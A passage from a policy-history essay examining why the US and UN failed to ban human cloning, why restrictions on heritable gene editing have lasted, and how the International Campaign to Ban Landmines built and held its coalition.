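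Some states did act on the concern about eggs. California barred researchers from paying women more than their expenses, and Massachusetts and Missouri also restricted payment. In 2013 a team led by Shoukhrat Mitalipov in Oregon became the first to obtain stem cells from cloned human embryos, but publicly funded laboratories in California could not use the cells because the team had paid women up to $5,000 for their eggs. The alliance may not deserve much credit for these limits, since the National Academy of Sciences, which supported research cloning, also endorsed unpaid donation. Supporters of research could accept limits on buying eggs without giving up the research, but they could not accept a federal ban on cloned embryos on any terms.

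### Stem cells without embryos

By the time Mitalipov succeeded, cloning mattered much less. In November 2007, Shinya Yamanaka's team in Kyoto and James Thomson's in Wisconsin each reported turning ordinary human skin cells into cells that behaved much like embryonic stem cells, by adding four genes. The main medical argument for research cloning had been that it could produce cells with a patient's own DNA. The new method could do the same without eggs or embryos, so scientists had less reason to defend research cloning, and politicians in both parties had less reason to fight about it. This helps explain why nobody later made a serious effort to break the deadlock of 2002, though it came too late to explain the deadlock itself. A Republican congressman introduced another total ban in May 2013, the month of Mitalipov's announcement, but it made no progress.

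Congress has still not outlawed human cloning. The existing federal restrictions concern funding and safety, and both predate the alliance of 2001. A budget provision from the mid-1990s forbids federal spending on research that creates or destroys embryos, and the Food and Drug Administration maintains that cloning a person requires its permission, which it would refuse.

By 2015, according to The New Atlantis' *State Laws on Human Cloning*, seven states had banned all human cloning, and ten had banned producing cloned babies but allowed cloning for research. Most of the seven were conservative states, such as Oklahoma and the Dakotas, where abortion opponents could probably win without help from the left. Some state laws had expiry dates. Louisiana's lapsed in 2003 because the legislature didn't renew it, and one of Rhode Island's lapsed in 2010. California's legislature replaced its first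 law before it was due to expire at the start of 2003. More than half the states had no law on human cloning. New York was one of them, and in January 2026 a bill to prohibit human cloning there went to the state assembly's health committee, according to BillTrack50.

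## Why did the United Nations get no treaty against cloning babies?

On 7 August 2001, a week after the House of Representatives voted to ban all human cloning, several researchers told the US National Academy of Sciences that they planned to clone people. France and Germany were then leading an effort to get a United Nations treaty against it, according to McMahon's *UN* (2001), a Radio Free Europe report. No government opposed the goal, but the negotiations ended in March 2005 with only a non-binding declaration. The 34 states that voted against the declaration all wanted to ban cloning babies, according to VOA's *UN Approves Non-Binding Resolution on Cloning*.

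### The French and German proposal

France and Germany asked for a treaty that dealt only with reproductive cloning. Both already prohibited research cloning at home, so they were not protecting their own laboratories. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The United Nations Human Cloning Treaty Debate, 2000-2005*, they thought governments would never agree about research cloning, and hoped an easy first treaty would set a precedent for harder questions. Christian Much, a German legal adviser, explained the position to C-Fam, an anti-abortion group that lobbies at the UN. According to C-Fam's *UN Begins Considering “Clone and Kill” Convention*, he said that he shared the group's concern about research cloning, and that the limited treaty was a "tactical consideration" in a race against irresponsible scientists.

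In December 2001 the General Assembly set up a committee to consider a treaty on these terms. On Sabatier's theory, a coalition behind such a narrow demand should have been easy to hold together. But the Bush administration wanted a total ban, and by early 2002 the United States was lobbying other delegations against the narrower treaty. C-Fam's *Franco-German Partial-Cloning Ban Faces Broad Opposition at UN* quotes the American delegate calling the cloning of embryos for destruction "an equal affront to human life and dignity". Spain, Italy and Ireland also wanted the treaty to cover research cloning, as did the Holy See, which can speak in the Assembly but cannot vote.

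By the autumn about 40 states had taken this view. Arsanjani (2006), in *Negotiating the UN Declaration on Human Cloning*, counted ten states that had sponsored the original resolution and later opposed its approach, including Italy, Spain, Nigeria and Uganda.

Forty of the 191 states could not have won a vote, but any sizeable group could stop the treaty by refusing to agree. The Assembly's legal committee, on which every member sits, traditionally decides by consensus. A treaty also binds only the countries that join it, so France and Germany wanted nearly every country's support before they started drafting.

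### The states behind the wider ban

The supporters of a total ban were about as mixed as those in Congress. A writer who favoured the ban listed Russia, Saudi Arabia, Germany, and African and Pacific island states among its supporters, and complained that the press preferred to describe opponents of research cloning as anti-abortion fanatics (tothesource, 2005).

Their reasons varied too. Ethiopia's delegate said that human life began at conception. Uganda's delegate worried that women who supplied eggs would be exploited. The American delegate quoted President Bush making the same argument, which pro-choice feminists had used in Washington. Kenya's delegate compared cloning to human rights, on which governments had adopted one standard despite their different cultures. These speeches are in the United Nations' *Ethical Issues Stressed as Legal Committee Continues Debate on Two Draft Texts*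 (2004).

In Germany, an unlikely alliance of Greens, Christian Democrats and many Social Democrats disliked a treaty that seemed to tolerate research cloning, and early in 2003 parliament told the government to change its position. German law on embryos was the strictest in the world, a reaction to Nazi eugenics. Germany then looked for a treaty that would cover all cloning but be worded so that Britain and China could sign it. The Center for Genetics and Society reported that the United States would not accept such wording. Even the states that wanted a total ban therefore disagreed about how much to compromise to get one.

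### Two drafts and a vote to postpone

In April 2003, Costa Rica proposed a treaty against all human cloning. By the autumn, 45 states, including the United States, were sponsoring a resolution to begin negotiating one. Belgium led 14 states in backing a rival resolution, under which every country would have to ban reproductive cloning but could choose whether to ban, suspend or regulate research cloning.

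Belgium presented its proposal as a compromise, and it was one for Britain, which had at first wanted to leave research cloning entirely to national law. Opponents of research cloning could reasonably see it as a step backwards, because it listed regulated research among the acceptable choices, while the French and German proposal had not mentioned research cloning.

Before the committee could vote on either resolution, Iran moved to postpone the subject for two years. It spoke for the Organization of the Islamic Conference, an association of 57 mostly Muslim states. The motion passed on 6 November 2003 by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*. More than ten of the organisation's members voted against the motion. Uganda's delegate said she was in a difficult position because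 her country belonged to the organisation and also sponsored the total ban.

Britain and Singapore wanted to postpone negotiations because they feared a treaty might forbid research they allowed. France and Germany feared that negotiations would be too bitter to produce anything, and other governments hadn't made up their minds. Supporters of the total ban opposed the delay because they believed they had enough votes to start negotiations and would win over more countries once they did. In December the full Assembly shortened the delay to one year.

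Very little changed over the year. By October 2004 Costa Rica's resolution had more than sixty sponsors and Belgium's more than twenty. Britain said it would neither negotiate nor sign a treaty that banned research cloning. China dropped its objection to any mention of research cloning in the treaty and called this an important concession. Singapore's delegate complained of an "all-or-nothing attitude", according to the United Nations (2004).

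### From "human being" to "human life"

On 19 November 2004, a vote was due and neither side had been able to build a workable majority. Italy proposed that the Assembly adopt a non-binding declaration instead of a treaty. Its draft asked states to prohibit "the creation of human life through cloning". The United States ended its campaign for a treaty, and both sides accepted the Italian draft as a basis for further talks. The Progress Educational Trust reported that a campaigner for research cloning called this a "very good result" because a declaration would not discourage the countries pursuing the research. The Italian wording also let each country decide what creating a human life meant.

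Costa Rica's delegate later told the committee that Belgium and Costa Rica had been negotiating a text, and that Italy joined them when they got stuck. He said the result was essentially Belgium's language, except for "a small but clever change" from "being" to "life" (United Nations, *Summary record of the 28th meeting*, 2005).

The change mattered because "human being" can mean someone who has been born. A government that permitted research cloning could promise not to clone human beings and carry on as before, while Costa Rica could read the same promise as covering embryos. An embryo in a dish is harder to exclude from "human life". A 1998 European agreement had already left each country's law to define "human being", but supporters of the total ban refused to copy that solution, according to Arsanjani. South Korea's delegate objected that "human life" meant different things in different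 religions and cultures. Brazil's delegate pointed out that the committee had talked about cloning "human beings" for four years without complaint.

The final text was also ambiguous. It called on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as" they were incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. In English, "inasmuch as" can mean "because", which makes the sentence a call for a total ban, or "to the extent that", which could allow cloning for research. The French and Spanish versions use phrases that normally mean "to the extent that".

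Supporters of the declaration read it in opposite ways. The American delegate told the committee that it called on governments to ban all human cloning. Russia's delegate, who also voted for it, said it let governments develop research cloning under suitable laws. Supporters had agreed on an abstract formula, in Sunstein's sense, that left open the only question on which governments disagreed, which was whether to allow research cloning.

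### The votes of 2005

On 18 February 2005 Belgium tried to put reproductive cloning back into the text. The committee voted 59 to 47 to quote a 1997 declaration by UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, which said that states should not permit reproductive cloning. But it rejected, by 55 votes to 52, an amendment calling directly on states to prohibit it. The committee then approved its own declaration by 71 votes to 35. The full Assembly adopted it on 8 March by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions and 36 members absent. Seven of the absent states later said they had meant to vote in favour, but even with their votes, less than half the membership would have supported it.

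Most of the states that explained their no votes, including Britain, China, Japan, France and Sweden, said others might interpret the declaration as a ban on research cloning. Belgium and Venezuela also complained that it did not condemn reproductive cloning clearly enough.

At least three of the countries that voted no (France, Norway and Canada) banned all human cloning themselves. Norway had sponsored Costa Rica's resolution, but saw no merit in a non-binding text that divided the Assembly. Canada objected to the phrase "human life" because it touched on reproductive rights. Spain had been a leading supporter of the total ban, but it voted no after electing a socialist government that relaxed limits on stem cell research. Germany, which had started the negotiations with a narrow proposal, voted yes. A government's view of embryos therefore did not reliably predict its vote. Several governments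 that disapproved of research cloning cared more about getting a treaty that others would join.

Islamic states did not vote as a bloc. Of the 56 voting members of the Organization of the Islamic Conference, 23 voted for the declaration, one voted against, 18 abstained and 14 were absent. Turkey, speaking for the organisation, had said that a declaration would be valuable only if every state approved it. The Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban* gives another reported reason, that these countries disagreed about whether research on embryonic stem cells was legitimate medicine or the destruction of human life.

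Arsanjani, who worked in the UN's legal office, thought the policy was also safe because it kept these states from offending powerful friends on either side. It also strengthened their case for consensus in separate negotiations on nuclear terrorism, which mattered more to some of them. The policy weakened once the committee had voted anyway, and Bahrain, Djibouti, Iraq, Kuwait and Sierra Leone moved from abstaining in February to voting yes in March.

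President Bush said the international community had "spoken clearly", according to The Washington Times (2005), and C-Fam's *UN General Assembly Calls on Nations to Ban All Forms of Human* announced a "historic pro-life victory". The British ambassador said his country would remain "open for business". The Center for Genetics and Society, which opposed research cloning, thought the declaration mattered little.

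### Was half a ban better than none?

The best argument for holding out was that a narrow treaty could use up the support a wider one needed. Cloned babies frightened almost everyone, and that fear was the strongest political force for restricting any human cloning. Douglas Johnson of the National Right to Life Committee predicted that after a limited ban "the public will relax", leaving companies free to clone embryos for research. Opponents of research cloning also repeated two arguments from Congress, that a narrow ban would in effect authorise the destruction of embryos and that no government could enforce it.

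Supporters of the narrow treaty answered that it would not have stopped any country from banning more. It also would not have legalised anything, since research cloning was already lawful wherever no national law prohibited it. The charge of authorising research fits the Belgian plan better than the original one, which left the status of research cloning unchanged. Belgium also argued that a total ban would not bind the countries whose scientists were most able to clone, because those countries would not sign it. The other side never really answered this argument. Refusing the narrow treaty therefore saved no embryos in Britain or China, and it left the world without a binding rule against cloning babies.

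Johnson's prediction is harder to dismiss, because nobody can know whether a narrow treaty would have led to a wider one, as France and Germany hoped, or made people lose interest. But the holdouts gave up a ban on cloning babies to avoid the mere possibility of losing a wider ban. That makes sense only for someone who thinks destroying embryos is at least as bad as cloning babies. Many of them did think so, and the Holy See called destroying embryos the more serious offence.

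### Would the narrow treaty have passed alone?

The Assembly never voted on the narrow treaty on its own. The closest it came was Belgium's amendment of February 2005, which would have passed if four of the 42 abstaining states had supported it. Germany and Norway both abstained. Some of the 55 states that voted against the amendment might have accepted a separate treaty, because Honduras, which had introduced the text being amended, had asked its supporters to oppose every change. But the amendment was not binding, and some states might have been more cautious about a treaty.

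A narrow treaty would probably have won a simple majority in 2002, when about 40 states objected to it and the Assembly had recently agreed to consider one. By November 2003 this was much less certain, because 79 states were willing to go ahead with negotiations that would probably have been on a total ban.

Supporters of a treaty against cloning babies never pressed for a decision on it. Belgium's delegate argued in 2004 that a treaty founded on a divided vote would add nothing. This was a good objection to Costa Rica's plan but a weaker one to Belgium's own, because Britain, China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore all favoured a treaty limited to reproductive cloning. Those countries could have bound themselves without the United States. The Council of Europe had done something similar in 1998, when it went ahead without the rest of the world and adopted the agreement that prohibited creating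 a person genetically identical to another and left national law to define "human being".

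## Why has the restriction on heritable gene editing lasted?

Congress never outlawed human cloning, but since December 2015 it has kept American companies and clinics from lawfully starting a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo. People were calling for such a rule before the cloning dispute began. Jeremy Rifkin, who later published the progressives' statement against cloning, wrote a resolution in June 1983 asking Congress to prohibit the genetic engineering of human germline cells (eggs, sperm and the cells that produce them), though nobody yet knew how to do it.

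### Falwell, Wallis and the human germline

About 60 Christian leaders signed the resolution, according to Christianity Today's *Diverse Christian Leaders Unite against Genetic Engineering*. They included Jerry Falwell, founder of the conservative lobby Moral Majority, and Jim Wallis of Sojourners, a left-wing evangelical community. Time's *Clergymen warn about the implications of genetic engineering* also lists Jewish leaders and the heads of five large Protestant denominations. Christianity Today believed that no group of leaders so diverse had united behind a specific piece of social legislation that century.

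They opposed using this method both to cure inherited diseases and to improve healthy people. Rifkin objected that there would be "no logical place to stop" (Hilts, 1983, *Clergymen Ask Ban on Efforts To Alter Genes*). If doctors engineered away diabetes and sickle cell anaemia, he asked, why would they not go on to short sight, colour blindness and left-handedness?

Some of the signers were already disagreeing with the resolution by the time it reached the newspapers. Rabbi Wolfe Kelman, who led an international association of Conservative rabbis, told Hilts that he would not object to work that directly benefited a living person. Moral Majority's spokesman, Cal Thomas, said his group did not object to using genetic engineering to eliminate Tay-Sachs disease, a fatal inherited disorder. He suggested a federal commission to control the technology. The head of the Episcopal Church treated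 the resolution as a way to start a national discussion. James Draper, the president of the Southern Baptist Convention, came closest to defending the text as written, saying, "We just shouldn't do it."

Some of this may have been confusion. Doctors can alter genes in a patient's blood or liver without changing what the patient's children inherit, so Kelman's exception may have been compatible with the resolution. Still, the signers had endorsed an absolute rule without agreeing on what it covered, much as Howard Zinn and others did with Rifkin's cloning statement 19 years later.

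The critics disagreed with the signers less than their language suggested. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate in biology, accused the clergy of being willing to let future children suffer, then said he agreed with them "on technical grounds" and rejected only the absolute prohibition. He wanted a commission to monitor the science, which was roughly what Moral Majority's spokesman wanted. The Association for Retarded Citizens, a charity for people with intellectual disabilities, opposed any restriction that might stop research into cures. Many disability-rights advocates have since supported restrictions.

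Congress passed no prohibition. In 1985 it created a Biomedical Ethics Board of senators and representatives to study human genetic engineering, among other subjects, but disputes over abortion had paralysed the board by the end of the decade. A National Institutes of Health committee that reviewed gene therapy proposals was more effective. In 1985 it announced that for the present it would not consider proposals to alter the germline. Scientists gave up nothing, because they had no such proposals ready.

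### The appeal against gene patents

In May 1995 Rifkin and Jaydee Hanson, a United Methodist official, gathered a still larger group. More than 185 leaders from 80 faiths and denominations backed the Joint Appeal Against Human and Animal Patenting. They opposed patents on genetically engineered animals and on human genes, cells, organs and embryos. A Southern Baptist, a Methodist bishop, a Reform rabbi and the director of the American Muslim Council attended the press conference.

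The organisers had apparently learned from 1983, and stressed that the signers objected only to anyone owning genes, which they regarded as God's creation. The signers did not oppose genetic engineering to make drugs or cure diseases. A Baptist and a Reform rabbi could therefore agree on the objection without discussing which treatments were permissible.

The 1995 appeal made a narrower demand than the 1983 one and had more supporters, but it did not persuade Congress to stop gene patents. The Patent Office had been granting them for years, and biotechnology companies defended this property, arguing that they needed patents to earn back their investment. The 1983 signers had instead faced professors defending something that was still a distant possibility.

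They later got two of the things they wanted, by other means. In 2004 Congress barred the Patent Office from spending money to issue patents on human organisms, including embryos. Dave Weldon, who sponsored the House cloning ban, had proposed this as a rider, a condition attached to a spending law. Congress made the patent restriction permanent in 2011. The Supreme Court ended patents on naturally occurring human genes in 2013, after civil-liberties lawyers sued on behalf of scientists and patients. Inventors can still patent engineered animals.

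### The Oviedo Convention

The first binding international rule on heritable gene editing is Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on human rights and biomedicine. The treaty opened for signature in April 1997, about six weeks after the news of Dolly, and the agreement on cloning was added to it in 1998. Article 13 allows doctors to modify the human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if they do not aim to change the genes of any descendants.

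Government experts drafted the treaty, and its adoption didn't depend on holding together an alliance like Rifkin's. The Council's parliamentary assembly had already called in 1982 for a right to inherit genes that had not been artificially changed, with medical exceptions. About 30 countries have ratified the treaty. Germany thought its protections were too weak and Britain thought its limits on embryo research were too strict, so neither signed, but both ban gene-edited babies under their own laws.

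Article 13 has no end date. A Council of Europe committee re-examined it in 2021, after gene editing had become far more practical, and decided against changing it.

### A hundred words in a budget

The American restriction is much more makeshift. Robert Aderholt, an Alabama Republican, chaired the House subcommittee that writes the budget of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). His rider became law in December 2015, when President Obama signed a spending bill of more than a trillion dollars that included it as one short passage. Aderholt did not have to find 60 senators who supported the restriction itself, as opponents of cloning had needed to do for their ban, because Congress had to pass the spending bill anyway.

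A developer must apply to the FDA before testing an unapproved drug or biological product on people, and the FDA considers that this requirement covers an edited embryo intended for pregnancy. The trial may start 30 days after the agency receives the application, unless the agency objects. If the rider had only forbidden FDA staff to work on these applications, a trial could have begun after 30 days without any review.

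The rider, Section 734 of Congress's fiscal 2027 spending bill, therefore has two parts. It forbids the FDA to use its funds to acknowledge an application for research in which someone creates or modifies a human embryo "to include a heritable genetic modification", and it provides that any such application "shall be deemed to have not been received". The 30 days never start, so the trial cannot lawfully begin.

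Scientists can still edit embryos in the laboratory with private money, because that doesn't require FDA permission. Abortion opponents had rejected the same arrangement for cloning, yet conservatives in Congress have defended the gene-editing rider for a decade. The older rider against federal spending on research that destroys embryos may have made the arrangement easier to accept.

The rider must be renewed because spending laws normally last a year. Section 703 of the same bill makes most of the money available only for the current fiscal year, which ends on 30 September, and a condition on that money ends with it. But the committees usually start from the previous year's text, so the rider tends to stay in unless somebody takes it out.

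In May 2019, after Democrats had won control of the House, the subcommittee approved a bill without the rider. Some patients and researchers had been asking for an exception for mitochondrial replacement, which Britain had legalised in 2015. Doctors combine the parents' nuclear DNA with a donor's egg so that the child does not inherit a disease of the mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy. The FDA counts the result as a heritable change, so the rider blocks it. But He Jiankui had announced his edited babies only six months earlier, and dropping the rider looked like permission to repeat his experiment. In June the full Appropriations Committee, which also had a Democratic majority, restored the rider.

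The House passed its fiscal 2027 bill, with the rider, on 4 June 2026 (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026, *Riders on the Storm Part 1*). Western Caucus' *FY27 Agriculture, Rural Development, Food and Drug Administration, and Related Agencies*, a summary for the House debate, listed "retaining the gene editing provision" among the ways the bill supported the Trump administration. The new fiscal year began without a full-year budget, under a temporary law signed on 2 September that funds the government through 11 December (White House, 2026, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*).

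The rider has carried over into this temporary law without anyone mentioning gene editing. According to the first section of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A—Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027*, agencies continue to receive money "under the authority and conditions" of the 2026 laws, which included the rider. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own FDA bill on 10 November, and the two chambers must agree on a text before a full-year law can replace the temporary one. If the rider lapsed, the FDA would have to consider an application for a trial, but it could still refuse the trial as unsafe.

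### The scientists' own restraint

He Jiankui had edited the embryos of twin girls to try to make them resistant to HIV. When he presented the work at an international summit in Hong Kong in November 2018, the organisers called it irresponsible. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice.

In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called for a moratorium on heritable gene editing in the journal *Nature*. They included Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, two pioneers of Crispr, the tool He Jiankui had used to edit DNA. They wanted governments to pledge that for a fixed period, perhaps five years, they would not let anyone start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. After that, each country could set its own policy, provided that it gave public notice, weighed the evidence openly and found broad agreement among its citizens.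 Laboratory research could continue, as could treatments that did not affect descendants.

Governments never jointly adopted the plan. If they had, the five years would have ended in 2024, just before the first group of companies announced plans to edit embryos.

In May 2025 three gene-therapy groups, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine (a trade association) and two professional societies, called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable gene editing. They estimated that the research needed to understand the risks would take "much more than a decade", according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance*. By that estimate, the moratorium would end before the research was finished.

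These three bodies come closest to being the restriction's version of Yandle's bootleggers. Their members develop treatments that edit the cells of living patients, such as Casgevy, which the FDA approved for sickle cell disease in 2023. Gene therapies often cost millions of dollars per patient, while Lucas Harrington, who later co-founded the embryo-editing company Preventive, estimated that editing an embryo might cost only a few thousand. A baby harmed by editing could also frighten patients and investors away from gene editing altogether. The companies therefore have commercial reasons to support a moratorium, but their public arguments don't prove that these reasons motivated them, and the medical objections are strong enough to explain their support on their own.

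The Broad Institute in Massachusetts, where scientists developed newer and gentler versions of Crispr, requires companies that want a licence for its tools to agree not to modify the human germline. This private rule needs no vote in Congress, but it binds only those who need the licence.

### The companies of 2025 and 2026

Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who edited embryos for research in Oregon, told Undark that in six years he had seen no sign that anyone wanted to take the technique to the clinic. In 2025, several companies that wanted to do so appeared at once.

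Preventive, whose investors include Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, has raised about $30 million. It says it wants to find out whether editing can safely correct serious inherited diseases. Manhattan Genomics promised to prevent thousands of diseases and advocated changing Aderholt's rider, but closed in March 2026 after a conflict between its founders. One of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics, which says it will operate only in the United States and obey the law. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies* (Stein, 2026) reports that the company is testing its technology on cells in New York and hopes to show that the benefits of editing embryos outweigh the risks. Bootstrap Bio, whose website includes the line "And why should only the smart have access to smart genes?", is more interested in intelligence.

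In June 2025, about 100 people met in Berkeley to discuss such plans, including some who hope that more intelligent children will be better able to deal with AI. Max Berry, a co-founder of the company Nucleostream, told the group that with enough money someone could implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. That month, Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who now advises Preventive, thought the technique would be ready in three to five years.

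The main difficulty is that Crispr may edit some of an embryo's cells and miss others, or change different cells in different ways. Doctors can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so a good result from those cells does not prove the rest are healthy. In a 2020 report, the American and British science academies found it "difficult to envision" a test that could. Crispr can also cut DNA in the wrong place or delete a whole chromosome.

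Newer methods change DNA without cutting both strands. One method, prime editing, caused fewer than one unwanted insertion or deletion per 500 edits when researchers tested it in cells outside the germline. In a conference abstract, a team from Columbia University and the company Genomic Prediction reported that a related method, base editing, worked efficiently and precisely in human embryos. Dieter Egli, who leads the Columbia laboratory, cautioned that nobody had tested these tools extensively in embryos. Mikhalchenko thinks a well-funded company could solve the problem of unevenly edited embryos for particular diseases within a few years.

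Even a safe technique would have few patients. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already use in vitro fertilisation and choose a healthy embryo. Editing would mainly help couples whose embryos would all inherit the disease, for instance because both parents have it. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 disorders, which put the number of births to such couples in the United States at fewer than a dozen a year. But the academies' report estimated that there might be up to 200 such couples in India for the blood disorder beta thalassemia, and possibly thousands in sub-Saharan Africa for sickle cell disease.

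Berry accepted that few patients need editing but drew the opposite conclusion from most doctors, telling the Berkeley meeting that heritable editing was "only for enhancement" and that most people in the room wanted smarter babies. Enhancement would give the companies a much larger market, but it is what Rifkin warned of in 1983. Intelligence also depends on so many genes that editing a few might make little difference.

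### Agreement, inertia and weak demand

Broad moral agreement does not seem enough to explain why the restriction has lasted, though supporters would probably prefer that explanation. Religious leaders as different as Falwell and Wallis wanted a restriction, and almost nobody defended He Jiankui. But opposition to cloning babies was at least as widespread, and Congress still failed to ban the practice. Agreement on gene editing is also weaker than it looks, because people's answers depend heavily on the question. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey of 20 countries, majorities in every country favoured editing to treat a serious disease that a baby would have at birth, but majorities in 16 of them also called research on gene editing a misuse of technology.

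People agree more firmly about who should decide. Rifkin's resolution stated that no individual or group could make such choices for the whole species. More than 40 years later, Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, told Undark that there was almost a consensus against leaving the question to individual customers. This view is closer to the shared principle that Rawls thought a stable agreement needs. But it doesn't settle what a legislature should decide, and a society could vote democratically to permit editing.

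The favourable default explains more of why the restriction has lasted. Since 2015, people who want to permit trials of edited embryos have had to remove a provision from a bill that both chambers must pass. A similar rider, which bans federal money for research that destroys embryos, suggests how much this matters. Universities and patients' groups were strong enough to help stop the cloning ban, but they never got rid of the funding rider, even when Democrats controlled Congress. It did lose some of its force, because successive administrations decided that the government could fund work on stem cells once somebody else had paid to destroy the embryos.

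The gene-editing rider had so little opposition for its first ten years mainly because the technique is unsafe and very few families need it, not because of inertia alone. Research cloning, by contrast, had patients' groups to lobby for it. Biotechnology companies have so far had better prospects with treatments for living patients, and universities had little reason to fight the rider because it did not restrict laboratory research. This explanation also applies outside the United States. Some countries have no effective rule against edited babies, yet Mikhalchenko saw no rush to clinical use before 2025.

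Weak demand therefore probably kept the restriction from being tested, and the default has made it hard to remove now that a few companies want to remove it. If editing became safe, the allies would have less to agree on. The scientists in 2019 asked only for a pause, and Moral Majority's spokesman was ready to accept cures in 1983. The remaining opponents would be people who reject any heritable change, as Draper did, and people who object only to enhancement.

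The companies may go abroad rather than wait for Congress. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that Preventive was considering experiments in the United Arab Emirates. Bootstrap Bio has discussed trials on adults in Próspera, a Honduran economic zone with loose rules on medical research. Aderholt's rider applies only to the FDA, and neither the Emirates nor Honduras belongs to the Oviedo Convention.

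## How did the landmine campaign hold together, and why have states left its treaty?

Governments that wanted to ban antipersonnel landmines went ahead with a treaty in 1997 without the United States, Russia or China. Governments that wanted a treaty against cloning babies faced a similar obstacle a few years later, but they waited for an agreement that never came. The landmine campaign is still active 34 years after it began. However, five countries, all neighbours of Russia, left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026, and Ukraine says it has suspended the treaty while it is at war. The landmine alliance has held together better than the restriction it won, whereas the American rule on sulphur in petrol lasted longer than the alliance behind it.

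### Six organisations become a thousand

A bullet paralysed Bobby Muller, a lieutenant in the US Marines, in 1969. He later led a veterans' foundation that provided artificial limbs for people injured by mines. According to the Swiss publisher Rüffer & Rub, he and his colleagues wanted to do more, and in autumn 1991 he called Jody Williams, who had spent years trying to change American policy in Central America. Muller hired her to organise a campaign against landmines. It began with three people in a room on Thanksgiving weekend, Williams told VTDigger, a Vermont news site, and for years few people listened.

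In October 1992 Muller's group, the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines with five other groups. Human Rights Watch and Physicians for Human Rights were also American, Handicap International was French, Medico International was German, and the Mines Advisory Group, which clears mines, was British. *International Campaign to Ban Landmines*, a short history on the Nobel Prize website, lists their three requests: an international ban on using, making, storing and transferring the mines, more money for clearing them, and more money for helping victims.

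Only the ban was controversial among the campaign's three goals, so together they were not a package demand. No member had a reason to object to funding for clinics and clearance teams, and some members ran such clinics and teams themselves. The campaign refused to consider exceptions to the ban. When American diplomats wanted to change the definition of an antipersonnel mine during the final negotiations in 1997, the campaign's American branch put out a press release titled "When Is an Antipersonnel Landmine Not a Mine?—When It Is American".

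Refusing exceptions also helped the members avoid many arguments. If the campaign had accepted some mines, such as those that destroy themselves after a few weeks or those along one dangerous border, its members would have had to agree on which ones. A former officer and a pacifist would probably have chosen differently.

Recruiting was fairly easy because mines already affected many groups' work. Williams (1999), in *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines*, recalled that mines had forced human rights, refugee, children's, medical and development organisations to change how they worked in the countries they were trying to help. The six founders formed a steering committee in 1993, and in 1996 and 1997 they added national campaigns from Afghanistan, Cambodia, Kenya and South Africa. By the end of 1997 the campaign had more than 1,000 member organisations in over 60 countries. Two years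 later it had over 1,400 in about 90 countries, according to *The Evolving Arms Control Agenda* (2000), a study of how the campaign influenced governments.

The alliance was less unlikely than these numbers suggest. Unlike feminists and abortion opponents, children's charities and refugee charities had not spent decades fighting each other. Among the partners, soldiers and peace activists had the most to disagree about.

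### Deminers, monks and generals

The organisations that cleared mines and treated the injured supplied most of the campaign's facts. They often knew better than the diplomats which mines lay where and what injuries they caused, and Williams thought this experience was the basis of the campaign's credibility. Some of the campaign's wider statistics were weaker. The Norwegian Nobel Committee (1997) repeated a common estimate that there were probably over a hundred million mines in the ground, but the following year a newspaper reported on a study that called the UN's figure of 110 million exaggerated.

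Religious groups brought moral authority and public support. In April 1996 Buddhist monks marched against mines in Phnom Penh, Cambodia. The country was one of the three most heavily mined in the world, by the State Department's estimate. *Understanding Landmines* (2020), from the Quaker lobby FCNL, argues against mines because they keep hurting civilians for decades after a ceasefire. That argument doesn't depend on whether war is ever justified, so it suited an alliance of pacifists and soldiers.

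The objection governments took most seriously was that armies needed landmines, and soldiers were best placed to answer it. In 1996 Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded American forces in the Gulf War, and 14 other retired commanders wrote an open letter asking President Clinton to lead efforts towards a "total and permanent international ban". The officers could help the campaign this way without joining a peace group, and campaigners called the letter a breakthrough, according to the British newspaper The Independent.

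A confidential letter urging Clinton to work towards eliminating the mines "in our lifetimes" also leaked to the press, according to *Influence and Outcome*, a study of American landmine policy. On 16 May 1996 Clinton announced an international effort to ban them. He said that mines left behind after wars killed or maimed more than 25,000 people a year (Clinton 1996, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*).

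But Clinton did not want to give up mines in Korea. The veterans' foundation and Human Rights Watch replied in July 1997 with a report based on 15 volumes of the US Army's own documents. According to Human Rights Watch's *Retired Generals Renew Call for Total Antipersonnel Mine Ban* (1997), the documents show the devastating effect of American mines in Korea and Vietnam. Hank Emerson, a retired lieutenant general, said that antipersonnel mines had caused "a very high proportion of our casualties in Vietnam".

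That same month, however, 24 retired four-star generals wrote to Clinton urging him to resist any moratorium on self-destructing mines, Kozaryn (1997) reported for the Pentagon in *Military Leaders Oppose Bill Outlawing Anti-personnel Land*. They opposed a proposal by Senators Patrick Leahy and Chuck Hagel to end government spending on new deployments of antipersonnel mines from 2000. The generals who supported the campaign therefore could not claim to represent military opinion. They did show that it was divided, which gave politicians some protection against the charge of endangering soldiers, though not enough in the United States.

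### A campaign without an office

The campaign had no secretariat or headquarters. Williams wrote that this was deliberate, because members might stop working if they could leave the work to a central office. Each organisation and national campaign chose methods that suited its purpose and its country's politics. A veterans' group could therefore talk about dead soldiers while a development charity talked about fields nobody could plant.

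The members still coordinated closely. They met regularly to agree on strategy, and ended each meeting with a plan of steps they thought they could achieve. Between meetings, the organisers constantly sent out news, at first by fax and, from about 1996, mostly by e-mail. Williams recalled that faxes were new enough to seem urgent, so people answered them. She also thought that outsiders exaggerated the importance of e-mail, and that travel and personal friendships mattered at least as much. Members often heard about a government's policy change before other governments did, which gave diplomats a reason to talk to them.

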